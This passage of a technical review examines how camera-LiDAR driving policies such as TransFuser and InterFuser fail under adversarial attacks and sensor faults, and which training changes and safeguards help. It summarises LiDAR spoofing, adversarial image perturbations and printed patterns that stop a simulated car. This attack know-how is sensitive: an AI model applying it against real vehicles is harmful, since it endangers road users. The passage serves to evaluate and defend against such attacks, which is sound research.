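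The attack was less effective without detailed knowledge. An object optimised on one dataset succeeded in only 17% to 18% of cases on the other, although differences in cameras and image resolution could explain part of the drop. The study used only recorded data, with no printed object and no driving.

### False points and shared delays

LiDAR spoofing attacks one sensor more directly. The attacker sends laser pulses to the LiDAR to make it record points where there is no surface. Checking the scan against the camera image seems like a strong defence, since the camera still shows an empty road.

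*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that gets around this check by adding a few tens of false LiDAR points in line with a real object, as viewed from the car. The attacker needs no knowledge of the perception software. The attack compromised three LiDAR-only designs and all five camera-LiDAR models tested. Those five models combined the sensors at different stages, so the weakness wasn't specific to one method of fusion.

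This happens partly because a camera measures an object's direction far more precisely than its distance. If a real car is 40 metres ahead and false LiDAR points suggest one at 15 metres in the same direction, the image does contain a car in that direction, so a camera that is working perfectly appears to confirm the false reading. The "both" rule from the arithmetic above would also fail here, unless it required the sensors to agree on distance.

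The software that combines the sensors can also make them fail together. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) report in *ADPerf* that Apollo treats the LiDAR as its main sensor and waits for a LiDAR scan before adding camera data. The version of Autoware they studied detects obstacles from the LiDAR alone. A slow LiDAR detector therefore delays the whole system, however quickly the camera's detector finishes.

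Pham and colleagues altered LiDAR scans so that the detectors reported more objects and took longer. The average delay grew by up to 11.5 milliseconds. Even this small increase matters because a system that runs ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per scan and discards any scan that takes longer. The share of discarded scans rose by 9%, which significantly changed the forecasts of other vehicles' movements. Nothing was wrong with the camera in these tests, but a design that waits for the LiDAR could not use its images in time.

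### From a missed detection to a planned path

Apart from Apollo's crashes into the altered cone, these results show what a perception system outputs, while the third premise is about what the car does. The two are closely linked in Apollo because it plans around the obstacles on its list, and the cone was missing from that list in every frame of every run.

An end-to-end driving policy has no such list to work from, and the *Fail2Drive* tests showed that TransFuser++'s detected boxes predict its path poorly. An attack that removes a box might leave enough of the object in the network's features for the car to avoid it. Another attack might leave every box in the right place but disturb the features so much that the car swerves on an empty road.

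The definition of a miss adds another gap. Tu and colleagues count a car as detected only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than 0.7, measured as the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Take a car 4 metres long and a predicted box of exactly the right size, 75 centimetres too far forward. The overlap is

$$\frac{4 - 0.75}{4 + 0.75} = 0.68$$

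and the car counts as missed. A planner that received this box would still brake for it, perhaps a little late.

Tu and colleagues treat each car in each frame as a separate case, so their 35% on KITTI doesn't measure how long any one car stays hidden. The altered object might hide about a third of cars throughout an approach, which would be extremely dangerous. Or it might hide every car in about a third of frames, giving a system that runs ten times a second many chances to react. Braking or steering complicates this further by changing the angle from which the sensors record the object.

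Researchers who attack end-to-end policies can avoid some of these problems by measuring the path directly. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, alter only the camera image and define success as a planned path $\mathbf{y}'$ that differs from the original path $\mathbf{y}$ by more than a set amount:

$$\lVert \mathbf{y}' - \mathbf{y} \rVert > \varepsilon$$

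This definition includes failures in which no object goes missing, such as a misread lane, but it doesn't separate dangerous changes from harmless ones. A new path that stops 4 metres short of the original endpoint because the car brakes for no reason has the same final-point error as one that ends 4 metres to the left of that endpoint, where the car may be in the oncoming lane.

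## Corrupted sensor input to complete driving policies

In a closed-loop test, the car drives the path and the simulator records what it hits, so testers don't have to define a harmful change to the path. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AD²* on two camera-LiDAR policies, the 2022 TransFuser and InterFuser. They disturbed the camera images but not the LiDAR or any other sensor. Under continuous blur, TransFuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74.24 to 1.47.

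### Blur, coloured strips and false objects

The three disturbances imitate different attacks on a camera. The first blurs the image, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second puts coloured strips across the image, as electromagnetic interference can. The third adds faint patterns that object detectors tend to mistake for real objects. The researchers assumed the attacker had no access to the driving policy, so they did not tailor the disturbances to TransFuser or InterFuser.

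The simulator ran at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues disturbed every frame, every fourth frame, or every eleventh frame (a little less than twice a second). The table gives the driving scores.

| Disturbance | TransFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
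| False objects, fainter | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| False objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Strips, mild | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Strips, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Strips, severe | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Blur is the only disturbance with a regular pattern. Both scores fall as the share of blurred frames rises. With every frame blurred, TransFuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck 65% of the way along the route. LiDAR couldn't have helped with the red lights, but the collisions are harder to explain because the LiDAR was still measuring the surfaces around the car, up to 32 metres ahead.

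The false objects affected TransFuser differently. It kept to its lane, with an average distance from the lane centre of between 0.14 and 0.38 metres, compared with 0.23 metres in the undisturbed run, but it had between one and seven collisions in each run. It finished the route in 14 of its 18 disturbed runs. Its lane keeping and route completion do not show that it relied on LiDAR instead of the camera, because it was still receiving accurate target points, which pull the car towards the lane centre.

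### InterFuser's safety controller

InterFuser scored higher than TransFuser in 13 of the 18 pairs of disturbed runs and tied in one. Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller.

InterFuser uses a transformer to combine data from several cameras and a LiDAR. It predicts waypoints, a map of where objects are, and information about traffic rules. A hand-designed safety controller uses all three outputs to set the steering, throttle and brake within safety constraints, so InterFuser can brake for a car in the object map even if the waypoints lead into it. TransFuser instead passes its waypoints almost directly to its PID controllers. *Fail2Drive* found that TransFuser++ sometimes detects a vehicle and drives into it anyway, and a controller like InterFuser's could prevent some of those crashes.

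InterFuser's safety controller has no sensors of its own, so if blur removes a car from the network's object map, the controller cannot brake for it. This would explain why InterFuser's driving performance also collapsed when every frame was blurred.

InterFuser scored higher than TransFuser under continuous blur mainly because it got stuck sooner and had less distance in which to collect penalties. It covered only 9% of the route, about 104 metres, but had two collisions, ran a red light and spent 45% of its driving outside its lane. TransFuser covered about 733 metres. The collision rates work out at roughly 19 per kilometre for InterFuser and 15 for TransFuser, so the higher score doesn't mean that InterFuser drove more safely.

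The safety-controller explanation is more convincing for the milder disturbances, but the experiment doesn't isolate the controller's effect. InterFuser also has a different network, and Sahu and colleagues did not report results with the controller switched off.

### What one route can show

All these results come from a single 1.13-kilometre route, the first in Longest6. Each score also appears to come from a single run, since most are exact products of CARLA's penalties. For example, on a completed route, one vehicle collision gives a score of 60, two give 36 and three give 21.6, so the difference between 60 and 36 is one extra collision.

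The undisturbed scores are a weak baseline. TransFuser scored 100 on this route, but it averages around 50 or less over all 36 Longest6 routes with undisturbed cameras. With three copies combined, it hits 2.45 vehicles per kilometre on that benchmark, which would be nearly three on a route of this length. A few crowded routes raise that average, and this route may be an easy one. Still, half of TransFuser's disturbed runs had one to three collisions, which is not clearly worse than its ordinary driving, though eleven collisions in 733 metres is.

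In its undisturbed baseline run, InterFuser committed no infractions but drove so slowly, with unnecessary stops, that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It finished the route in 16 of its 18 disturbed runs and scored a perfect 100 in three runs with coloured strips. The strips may have suppressed some of its needless stops, but it is at least as likely that the undisturbed run was unlucky.

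Some of TransFuser's results are just as odd. Severe strips in every frame stopped it after about 3 metres, with no infraction. Severe strips in every fourth frame did no harm, but in every eleventh frame they lowered the score to 21.6. The fainter false objects did far more damage in every fourth frame than in every frame. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether a strip or false object covers something important at the wrong moment. That may be true, but traffic in CARLA also varies from run to run, and separating the two effects would require repeated runs.

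These objections do not undermine the finding that driving performance collapsed under heavy continuous blur, even with intact LiDAR. The collapse occurred in both policies, was far larger than ordinary variation, and fits the steady decline as more frames were blurred.

This experiment can't show whether LiDAR reduced the damage, because it has no camera-only control, the obvious choice being Latent TransFuser. If Latent TransFuser had scored 0.01 under the same blur, or had crashed twice as often as TransFuser, LiDAR would have offered some protection, though not enough. LiDAR would have contributed nothing if Latent TransFuser had driven as far as TransFuser with as few collisions.

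### Small changes to the image

Zhou, Sui and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to Enhance Traffic Rule Compliance of Imitation Learning*, tested smaller disturbances optimised with full knowledge of each network. They compared their camera-LiDAR policy, P-CSG, with InterFuser and "TransFuser+" (their name for the 2022 TransFuser). P-CSG differs from TransFuser in how it aligns the two sensors' features and in its training, which penalises traffic violations directly.

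The first attack, FGSM, shifts pixel values very slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The paper calls the second the Dot Attack. Collisions in the table include those with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. The undisturbed scores come from Town05 Long, a set of ten long CARLA routes. They are only an approximate baseline because the attacked InterFuser used a different PID controller.

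| Policy | Undisturbed driving score | FGSM: driving score | Route completion | Collisions per km | Dot Attack: driving score | Route completion | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-CSG | 59.1 | 12.8 | 22% | 2.6 | 36.6 | 76% | 0.07 |
| TransFuser, 2022 | 36.2 | 2.7 | 42% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 54% | 3.5 |
| InterFuser | 50.6 | 8.4 | 72% | 0.7 | 12.6 | 74% | 0.7 |

TransFuser's score again fell close to zero under attack. This time the result doesn't depend on one unusual run, since the standard deviations of its attacked scores were below one point. All three policies had LiDAR and lost a large part of their score, which is further evidence that a working LiDAR doesn't make a fusion policy safe when its camera input is wrong.

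Zhou, Sui and colleagues conclude that P-CSG is more robust than the other two policies. The Dot Attack results support this, as P-CSG collided about as rarely under that attack as without one. The FGSM results do not support it, because P-CSG had the highest driving score but covered the least distance and collided more than three times as often per kilometre as InterFuser, mostly with fixed objects. InterFuser drove 72% of the route and incurred penalties throughout, so this is another case in which a car scores higher by stopping sooner.

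The test is also relevant to Sahu and colleagues' explanation for InterFuser's smaller losses. Zhou, Sui and colleagues gave InterFuser the same PID controller as the other policies to make the comparison fair, and it still scored higher than TransFuser under both attacks. If that change also removed the safety controller, something else about InterFuser must explain its advantage. Otherwise, the result fits either explanation.

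### TransFuser under attack on recorded frames

Zeng and colleagues also used their flow-matching attack on TransFuser's camera input. The attack uses an image generator to make changes that are hard to notice. They ran this part of their study open loop, on frames from the dataset that Chitta and colleagues had collected for training. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane.

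| Attack on TransFuser's camera image | Highway frames: average shift in waypoints | Success rate | Busy intersection frames: average shift | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 4.9 m | 88% | 3.7 m | 69% |
| FGSM | 4.9 m | 90% | 4.2 m | 80% |
| PGD, a repeated version of FGSM | 6.0 m | 92% | 5.8 m | 85% |

The average shift may overstate the danger, because a needless stop could produce it. For example, if TransFuser's four waypoints lie 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres ahead and an attack makes it plan to stop where it is, the average shift is (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 5 metres. The success rates are more useful because only paths that break a safety rule count as successes. However, the car never drove those paths, so it had no chance to correct them in the next frame.

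All of these attacks used information from inside TransFuser. When Zeng and colleagues instead designed the disturbed images against SimLingo, the camera-only language-based policy, and showed them to TransFuser, the flow-matching attack succeeded in only 12.8% of cases, and none of the five other methods did better. Images designed against TransFuser and shown to SimLingo succeeded in 45% to 51% of cases. The 12.8% result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that any driving policy with a transformer backbone is highly susceptible.

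The attacks may have transferred poorly to TransFuser partly because its LiDAR input stayed correct. But the two policies also have very different image networks, and attacks often fail to transfer between dissimilar networks. Running the same test on Latent TransFuser, which doesn't use LiDAR, would help separate these explanations.

The closed-loop part of the study used only SimLingo, so it provides no evidence about fusion. It does show that route completion can be misleading, because a low score can come from either dangerous driving or a car that doesn't move. With one frame in ten disturbed by the flow-matching attack, SimLingo completed 17% of its routes on average and spent about 40% of its driving off the road. A colour-changing attack reduced route completion to zero because the car never set off, and it had no collisions. TransFuser seems to have failed in a similar way under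 severe strips, where it scored near zero after driving 3 metres with no infractions. Its near-zero score under continuous blur came from dangerous driving.

### Rules that overrule the network

The software around a network can also stop a bad prediction from reaching the steering. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this with three policies from the CARLA leaderboard, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. All three policies use cameras without LiDAR, so the study does not test sensor fusion. The researchers placed printed patterns in the simulated scene. These are content perturbations, but they worked by corrupting what the network inferred from the image.

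Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three policies. With TCP, the result was the same in three repeated trials, and random noise in the same place did not stop the car.

Patterns designed to make the car steer wrongly succeeded only partly. On a straight road, they made TCP's network plan a left turn, but the car did not turn. TCP and NEAT both use satellite positioning to compare the network's waypoints with the next navigation target. If the waypoints point too far from the target, a fixed rule overrides them and steers the car towards the target. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the attack caused a lane infraction, which confirmed that the rule had kept the car from turning.

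The attack on NEAT failed even with the rule off. The researchers attribute this to the PID controller. The attack had only weakened the planned right turn, and the controller still produced a steering command close to the normal one. When they bypassed the network and manually set a large, constant error in direction, the controller did not filter it out, and the car left its lane once the rule was off.

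The rule in TCP uses one source of information to protect against errors in another. It checks the camera-based plan against an independent position and discards the plan if they disagree too much, whereas TransFuser blends its sources. Wong and colleagues calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town they used.

This protection is narrow, however. The rule did not prevent the stopping attacks, because stopping in the road doesn't point the car in the wrong direction. Steering towards a map position also doesn't account for other traffic, so a policy following this rule could stay on its route and still drive into a parked car, much as TransFuser stayed in its lane and crashed when Sahu and colleagues added false objects. If the satellite position were wrong, the rule could replace a good plan with a bad one.

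### When the LiDAR is at fault

The tests so far corrupted only the camera input. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares TransFuser with its own fusion policy, VG-SAF, in closed-loop tests on Longest6 with faults in the camera, the LiDAR or both.

Their software produces eight kinds of camera fault, including blackouts, mud on the lens, glare and motion blur. The five LiDAR faults are more varied than simply losing the signal:

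| LiDAR fault | Effect on the scan |
|---|---|
| Signal failure | Jamming or false points across the whole scan |
| Range loss | Points disappear depending on their distance |
| Blocked sector | One wedge of the surroundings is empty |
| Speckle | False points scattered like dust |
| Feature noise | Random changes to cells that contain points |

Switching off a whole sensor can be the wrong response when only part of it is blocked. If mud covers the right side of the LiDAR, the points on the left are still correct and may be the best evidence of a parked car there. Tao and colleagues argue that TransFuser and similar policies can't reliably tell blocked areas from working ones, because they don't separately estimate whether the sensor was working properly in each cell. VG-SAF makes this estimate and uses it to reduce the influence of unreliable cells before the features reach the planner.

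VG-SAF outperformed TransFuser with camera faults, with LiDAR faults and with both. Both policies received camera and LiDAR data, so VG-SAF's lead suggests that TransFuser does not use all the usable information when a sensor is damaged. The lead does not measure how much the faults reduced TransFuser's performance, because VG-SAF could have been just as far ahead with clean sensors.

VG-SAF was also trained on the same types of faults used in the test. Tao and colleagues kept the test routes, random seeds and sampled severities separate from training to prevent memorisation of particular cases, but the policy had still seen mud on the lens during training. A TransFuser without that training would have a disadvantage unrelated to how it fuses its sensors.

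None of these studies tests a trained TransFuser with its LiDAR completely off and its camera still working. Chitta and colleagues found that Latent TransFuser completed more of its Longest6 routes than any other policy they compared, with no route deviations, but it had learned to drive without LiDAR from the start. Its results therefore don't show how a TransFuser trained with LiDAR would drive if its LiDAR grid were suddenly empty. Such a grid would have been very rare or absent in the training data, because even an empty road reflects laser pulses.

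Losing the LiDAR would also disable the safety check in the 2022 TransFuser's creeping rule, because with no laser points the check would always detect no obstacle. A car that had correctly stopped behind an obstacle would eventually creep forward by up to 6 metres, regardless of what the camera showed.

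## Training changes and safeguards that reduce the failures

A policy that has never encountered a car stopped in an intersection needs a different remedy from one whose camera lens is muddy. Some remedies change what the network learns, and others add a safeguard around the trained network.

| Remedy | Perturbation it addresses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on adversarial traffic | Traffic | AIM-BEV, closed loop |
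| An expert limited to what the policy can detect | None in particular | TransFuser v6, closed loop |
| Switching off one sensor during training | Sensor | Object detectors |
| Estimating reliability for each part of the scene | Sensor | VG-SAF, closed loop |
| Braking for nearby LiDAR points | Traffic and content | 2022 TransFuser and Latent TransFuser, closed loop |
| Detecting disturbed camera images | Sensor | Recorded images |

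### Retraining on adversarial traffic

Hanselmann and colleagues turned their attacks on AIM-BEV into training data. They collected about 300 scenarios in which the KING search made AIM-BEV crash but the expert found a safe way through. They held out 20% for testing, with no test route starting at the same place as a training route. The expert drove the other scenarios, and the researchers trained AIM-BEV further on those drives with its usual waypoint loss. They trained separate versions on ordinary traffic alone, on the KING scenarios alone, and on both.

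| Further training | Collision rate, held-out KING scenarios | Collision rate, Town10 intersections | Route completion, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% | 86.7 |
| Ordinary traffic only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% | 86.9 |
| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% | 90.2 |

Training only on ordinary traffic reduced the collision rate from 100% to 57.1%, while training that included the dangerous KING scenarios reduced it to 28.6%. The drop without dangerous examples may reflect a change in driving style, which can be enough to avoid adversarial cars that follow fixed paths. A fairer estimate of the KING scenarios' effect is therefore that they halved the collision rate, from 57.1% to 28.6%.

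The Town10 intersections provide better evidence that AIM-BEV learned to avoid collisions, because nobody timed the traffic there to hit it. More training on ordinary traffic alone didn't help. Training on both ordinary traffic and traffic timed to hit AIM-BEV reduced the number of routes with a collision from about 14 to 7 out of 82. The expert had collisions on three routes.

Training on the KING scenarios alone lowered route completion by only two points, and mixing in ordinary traffic restored it. However, the held-out scenarios are attacks on the original AIM-BEV, so the 28.6% figure doesn't measure how well the retrained policy would withstand attacks designed against it. A new search could find other weaknesses.

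Hanselmann and colleagues attacked TransFuser but did not retrain it. Retraining it with the same method could work, since the expert's drives can be recorded with a camera and LiDAR as easily as with a top-down grid. But TransFuser might improve less than AIM-BEV because it would have to detect each car as well as learn how to respond, whereas AIM-BEV receives the cars' outlines in its grid.

### An expert that reacts only to what the policy can detect

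A camera-LiDAR policy may have to copy an expert's manoeuvres without the information the expert used, as when the expert braked for hidden pedestrians. In December 2025, Nguyen and colleagues released LEAD, an expert and training dataset designed to reduce this mismatch in information.

LEAD uses the term "visibility asymmetry" for the problem of road users hidden from the policy. Its expert ignores moving road users outside the policy's camera view and accounts for darkness and weather when deciding what is visible. It reacts only to traffic lights within the camera's view. Since the policy often can't see a speed-limit sign, the expert also drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby traffic.

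Uncertainty asymmetry arises because the expert knows other cars' exact speeds and can safely leave much smaller margins than the policy. Suppose an oncoming car is 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, and the expert needs 3.8 seconds to turn across its path. The car will arrive in 4.0 seconds, so the expert goes. If the car is instead travelling at 11 metres per second and a policy that copies the expert underestimates its speed, the policy also goes, but the car arrives in 3.6 seconds and they crash.

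LEAD treats oncoming cars as larger than they are during such turns. If it added 3 metres to the front of the car in this example, the time available would fall to 3.7 seconds and the expert would wait. LEAD also brakes near visible hazards even when its exact forecast shows that the paths won't cross.

The third mismatch, intent asymmetry, is that the expert follows a detailed route while earlier versions of TransFuser received only one target point. A single point may not show whether the car should change lanes now or later. TransFuser v6 therefore receives the previous, current and next target points.

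Nguyen and colleagues introduced these changes in steps, with three training runs at each step. The table gives average driving scores.

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 TransFuser++, previous expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Same network, LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Final GRU removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Changing only the expert raised the policy's score on Longest6 v2 by 11.5 points, with the same network and amount of data. The expert's own score stayed at 73, and its route completion fell from 100% to 93%. An expert's driving score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a policy will learn from it.

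With more data and sensors, the best TransFuser v6 model scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2. Its Bench2Drive success rate was 86.8%, still about 10 points below the LEAD expert's.

The improvements also made TransFuser v6 leave its route more often, because it steered less strongly back towards the target point. LEAD's rules need tuning by hand for the simulator, and Nguyen and colleagues do not know whether the approach would work with human drivers as teachers.

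### How much of the improvement came from sensors

In the comparison of v6's sensor set-ups described earlier, adding either LiDAR or radar to the cameras raised the Bench2Drive success rate by a similar amount, to 85.6% with LiDAR and 85.3% with radar. Adding both did not raise it further, with a success rate of 84.3%.

The camera-only v6 scored 91.6 on Bench2Drive, 8 points more than the 2024 TransFuser++ with LiDAR. v6 also had a wider camera view and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new expert, but it shows that changes in training, design and camera coverage can improve a policy more than keeping its LiDAR does.

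LEAD may make the policy less likely to use LiDAR in some situations. In the version of v6 with a 140° camera view, a car approaching from behind can appear in the LiDAR scan but not in the image. If the expert ignores that car because it is outside the camera's view, the training data contains no example of reacting to it.

### Whether LEAD's gains carry over to perturbed scenes

When Town13 was withheld from training, v6 had an adjusted driving score of 4.0 on that town's long routes, compared with 2.1 for TransFuser++. v6 committed fewer infractions but completed less of each route (40% versus 50%). Including Town13 in v6's training data raised its adjusted score to 14.7, so its performance still depended heavily on whether it had been trained on the town.

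The same pattern appears on *Fail2Drive*, the benchmark of altered scenes by Gerstenecker and colleagues. v6's lead over TransFuser++ was about two thirds as large on the altered routes as on the standard ones. LEAD changes how the expert drives in CARLA's usual scenes but doesn't add roads blocked by hay bales or walls, so a policy trained on it can still rely on shortcuts learned from uniform scenes. This would also fit v6's repeated crashes into a vending machine that TransFuser++ usually avoided.

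Against the scripted red-light runner, v6 had far fewer collisions than TransFuser++. LEAD's larger safety margins could explain part of this, as could the differences in planning network and radar noted earlier.

Nguyen and colleagues also built a camera-only version, LTFv6, for benchmarks based on real recordings. On the second version of NAVSIM, which includes generated views from positions slightly off the recorded path, it scored 28.3, against 23.1 for the older Latent TransFuser. Adding LEAD data to its training raised the score to 31.4. These results suggest that LTFv6 recovers better from small deviations without using LiDAR. None of these benchmarks corrupts a sensor, so they don't show whether v6 would drive better with a blurred camera or a blocked LiDAR.

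### Training with one sensor switched off

Sensor dropout, also called modality dropout, is a more direct remedy for sensor faults. During training, the software sometimes replaces one sensor's input with blanks but keeps the expert's trajectory as the correct answer. If $p$ is the probability of blanking each sensor and the software never blanks both at once, the training loss is

$$(1-2p)\,\mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_C, x_L)\big) + p\,\mathcal{L}\big(y, f(0, x_L)\big) + p\,\mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_C, 0)\big)$$

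where $x_C$ is the camera input, $x_L$ is the LiDAR input and $y$ is the expert's answer. A network that ignores the LiDAR can do well on the first term, but it will do badly whenever the camera is blank.

The small linear model from Kim and Ghosh shows the effect. The weights are the same as before, with 3 for the camera-only quantity, 1 for the LiDAR-only one and 4 for the shared one. Suppose these quantities are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $p$ is 0.15. The table gives the expected squared error for different ways of reading the shared quantity.

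| Model | Both sensors working | Camera blank | LiDAR blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it all from the camera | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Splits it evenly (weights 2 and 2) | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Trained with dropout (weights 2.19 and 2.19) | 0.15 | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| Recognises a blank sensor and changes its weights | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Dropout makes the linear model give each sensor slightly too much weight, to compensate for when the other is missing. This causes a small error when both sensors work. A deep network can do better by detecting a blank input and relying fully on the other sensor, as in the last row. But a network that has learned to switch only when the image is blank may not switch when it is blurred.

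Dropout can also recreate the mismatch that LEAD removes. Suppose the expert stops at a red light and the software blanks the camera. The network is still trained to stop, but the LiDAR scan doesn't show the colour of the light. The network may learn to stop at every junction or to copy the other cars. Developers may therefore need a different expert for frames with a missing sensor, such as one that slows down and pulls over.

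Recent tests come mostly from object detection. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a camera-LiDAR detector trained with a dropout probability of 0.15. It kept 87.9% of its overall detection score without the camera and 79.7% without the LiDAR. The detector could therefore work with either sensor, but measuring how much dropout contributed would require a comparison with the same detector trained without it.

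The order of training can matter too. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes Grace-BEV, which first learns to detect objects from cameras alone and then learns to add LiDAR. This improved three detectors with clean inputs and in all five sensor-failure settings tested. Skipping the camera-only phase, or training everything together, severely weakened detection when the LiDAR failed. TransFuser trains its two branches together, without first training a complete camera-only fallback.

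Random dropout also trains the network as often on losing a sensor it barely uses as on losing one it depends on. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) proposes estimating the network's dependence on each sensor from its attention weights and switching off the dominant one during training. This could help driving policies that rely mostly on one sensor, although attention weights are an uncertain measure of influence. The study used a two-armed robot and noted that researchers have rarely tested vision loss while a real robot is performing a task.

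Driving seems to have a similar gap. A direct test would be to train TransFuser with and without sensor dropout, then switch off each sensor during closed-loop drives.

### Estimating reliability for each part of the scene

Tao and colleagues ran the closest closed-loop driving test on VG-SAF, the fusion policy that outperformed TransFuser under camera and LiDAR faults. They trained it on simulated faults instead of blanking a sensor (dropout), which they consider too coarse for local damage.

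In one approach, researchers use software that adds a fault to a clean recording and produces a mask that marks the damage at each pixel, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). Because the software generates the masks, nobody has to label the damage by hand. The researchers use the masks to train separate camera and LiDAR networks to estimate the uncertainty in each part of their input. They then freeze these networks and train the part that combines the sensor data.

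The estimated uncertainty $\bar{V}$ reduces the influence of each cell through the factor

$$e^{-\eta \bar{V}}$$

where $\eta$ is a learned number. With $\eta = 1$, a cell with no uncertainty keeps its full influence, while one with an uncertainty of 3 keeps about 5%. A second calculation divides trust between the camera and the LiDAR as a whole.

The approach requires an extra training stage and a realistic simulation of each kind of damage. It should help most with accidental faults, because an attacker could produce false LiDAR points that look normal, and the uncertainty estimate might then stay low.

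VG-SAF also estimates the uncertainty of its planned path. A separate safety program could use this estimate to slow the car when both sensors are badly damaged.

### Braking for nearby LiDAR points

The 2022 TransFuser already has a simple LiDAR safeguard, the rule that prevents it from creeping forward when laser points appear in a small box ahead. Chitta and colleagues also tested applying this rule throughout the drive. The rule bypasses the network, so it can stop the car even if the network fails to respond to an obstacle or receives a bad camera image.

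The table gives results for single trained copies, with Latent TransFuser using the LiDAR-based version of the rule.

| Policy | Rule active | Longest6 driving score | Route completion | Infraction score | Leaderboard driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | While creeping | 42.5 | 91% | 0.46 | 50.6 | 74% | 0.68 |
| TransFuser | Always | 49.5 | 91% | 0.55 | 41.9 | 59% | 0.77 |
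| Latent TransFuser | While creeping | 42.2 | 95% | 0.44 | 42.4 | 87% | 0.51 |
| Latent TransFuser | Always | 50.0 | 90% | 0.56 | 47.1 | 72% | 0.72 |

The rule raised TransFuser's Longest6 score by 7 points but lowered its leaderboard score by nearly 9. On the leaderboard, it reduced infractions but made the car complete much less of each route. Chitta and colleagues chose the box's size using Longest6, and they conclude that the rule doesn't generalise well to unfamiliar road layouts. On a tight bend, for example, a box straight ahead of the car could include a wall beside the road.

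TransFuser's 7-point gain is also uncertain. Its score with the rule always on had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across three evaluations, so the gain is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Latent TransFuser's 8-point gain is clearer, at about 2.4 times its standard error.

These results suggest that, on Longest6, a simple braking rule made better use of LiDAR than the fusion network did. Without the full-time rule, TransFuser and Latent TransFuser scored almost the same. Giving Latent TransFuser a LiDAR only for emergency braking added 8 points. On the leaderboard, however, fusion added more than the braking rule did (8 points versus 5), but each of those scores comes from a single submission.

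A small box also works only at low speeds. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. With braking of 6 m/s², it needs 1.3 metres to stop from 4 m/s but 8.3 metres from 10 m/s, not counting any delay before it brakes. A faster car therefore needs a longer box, which will probably contain more harmless objects.

The rule might have stopped TransFuser++ in front of the wall with a picture of a road, if the box had been long enough. It wouldn't help with red lights, and an attacker could stop the car by creating a few false laser points. InterFuser's safety controller may have similarly limited the car's progress, since it ran out of time on its undisturbed test route.

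### Detecting disturbed camera images

Sahu and colleagues designed a separate network, AD², to detect when something has disturbed the car's cameras. It compares the overlapping left, centre and right images, then compares images from two consecutive moments. A sudden coloured strip might break the match between neighbouring cameras or between consecutive images. AD² labels the current images as normal, blurred, containing false objects or containing coloured strips.

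After training on 11,210 examples from one Longest6 route, AD² correctly classified all 4,450 test examples from another. CyberDet, the best of the existing detectors in the comparison, reached 98.1%. AD² also needs little compute, with 1.1 million learned parameters and a detection time of 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

The perfect score covers only the three disturbances that AD² had trained on. The researchers also tried a method that identifies disturbed images as unusual without training on examples of attacks. It partly separated blurred images from normal ones, but did not separate images with false objects or coloured strips. A new kind of disturbance could therefore escape detection.

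Sahu and colleagues also assumed the attacker doesn't know about AD². They argue that fooling it would require sound waves or electromagnetic signals too precise to be practical. This argument is weaker for the false objects, which an attacker adds digitally and could adjust to fool both the driving policy and AD².

AD² may also raise false alarms. It raised none on 1,780 normal examples, but if the examples were independent, that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds. A system could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but it would then react later to a real attack.

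The researchers left how the car should respond to an alarm for future work. Stopping at every alarm would let an attacker halt the car by blurring its camera, and stopping on a motorway could itself cause a crash. The car could instead replace the disturbed image with a blank one and continue with a network trained using sensor dropout. That network would have been trained on blank images, but the car would still need another way to tell whether a traffic light was red.
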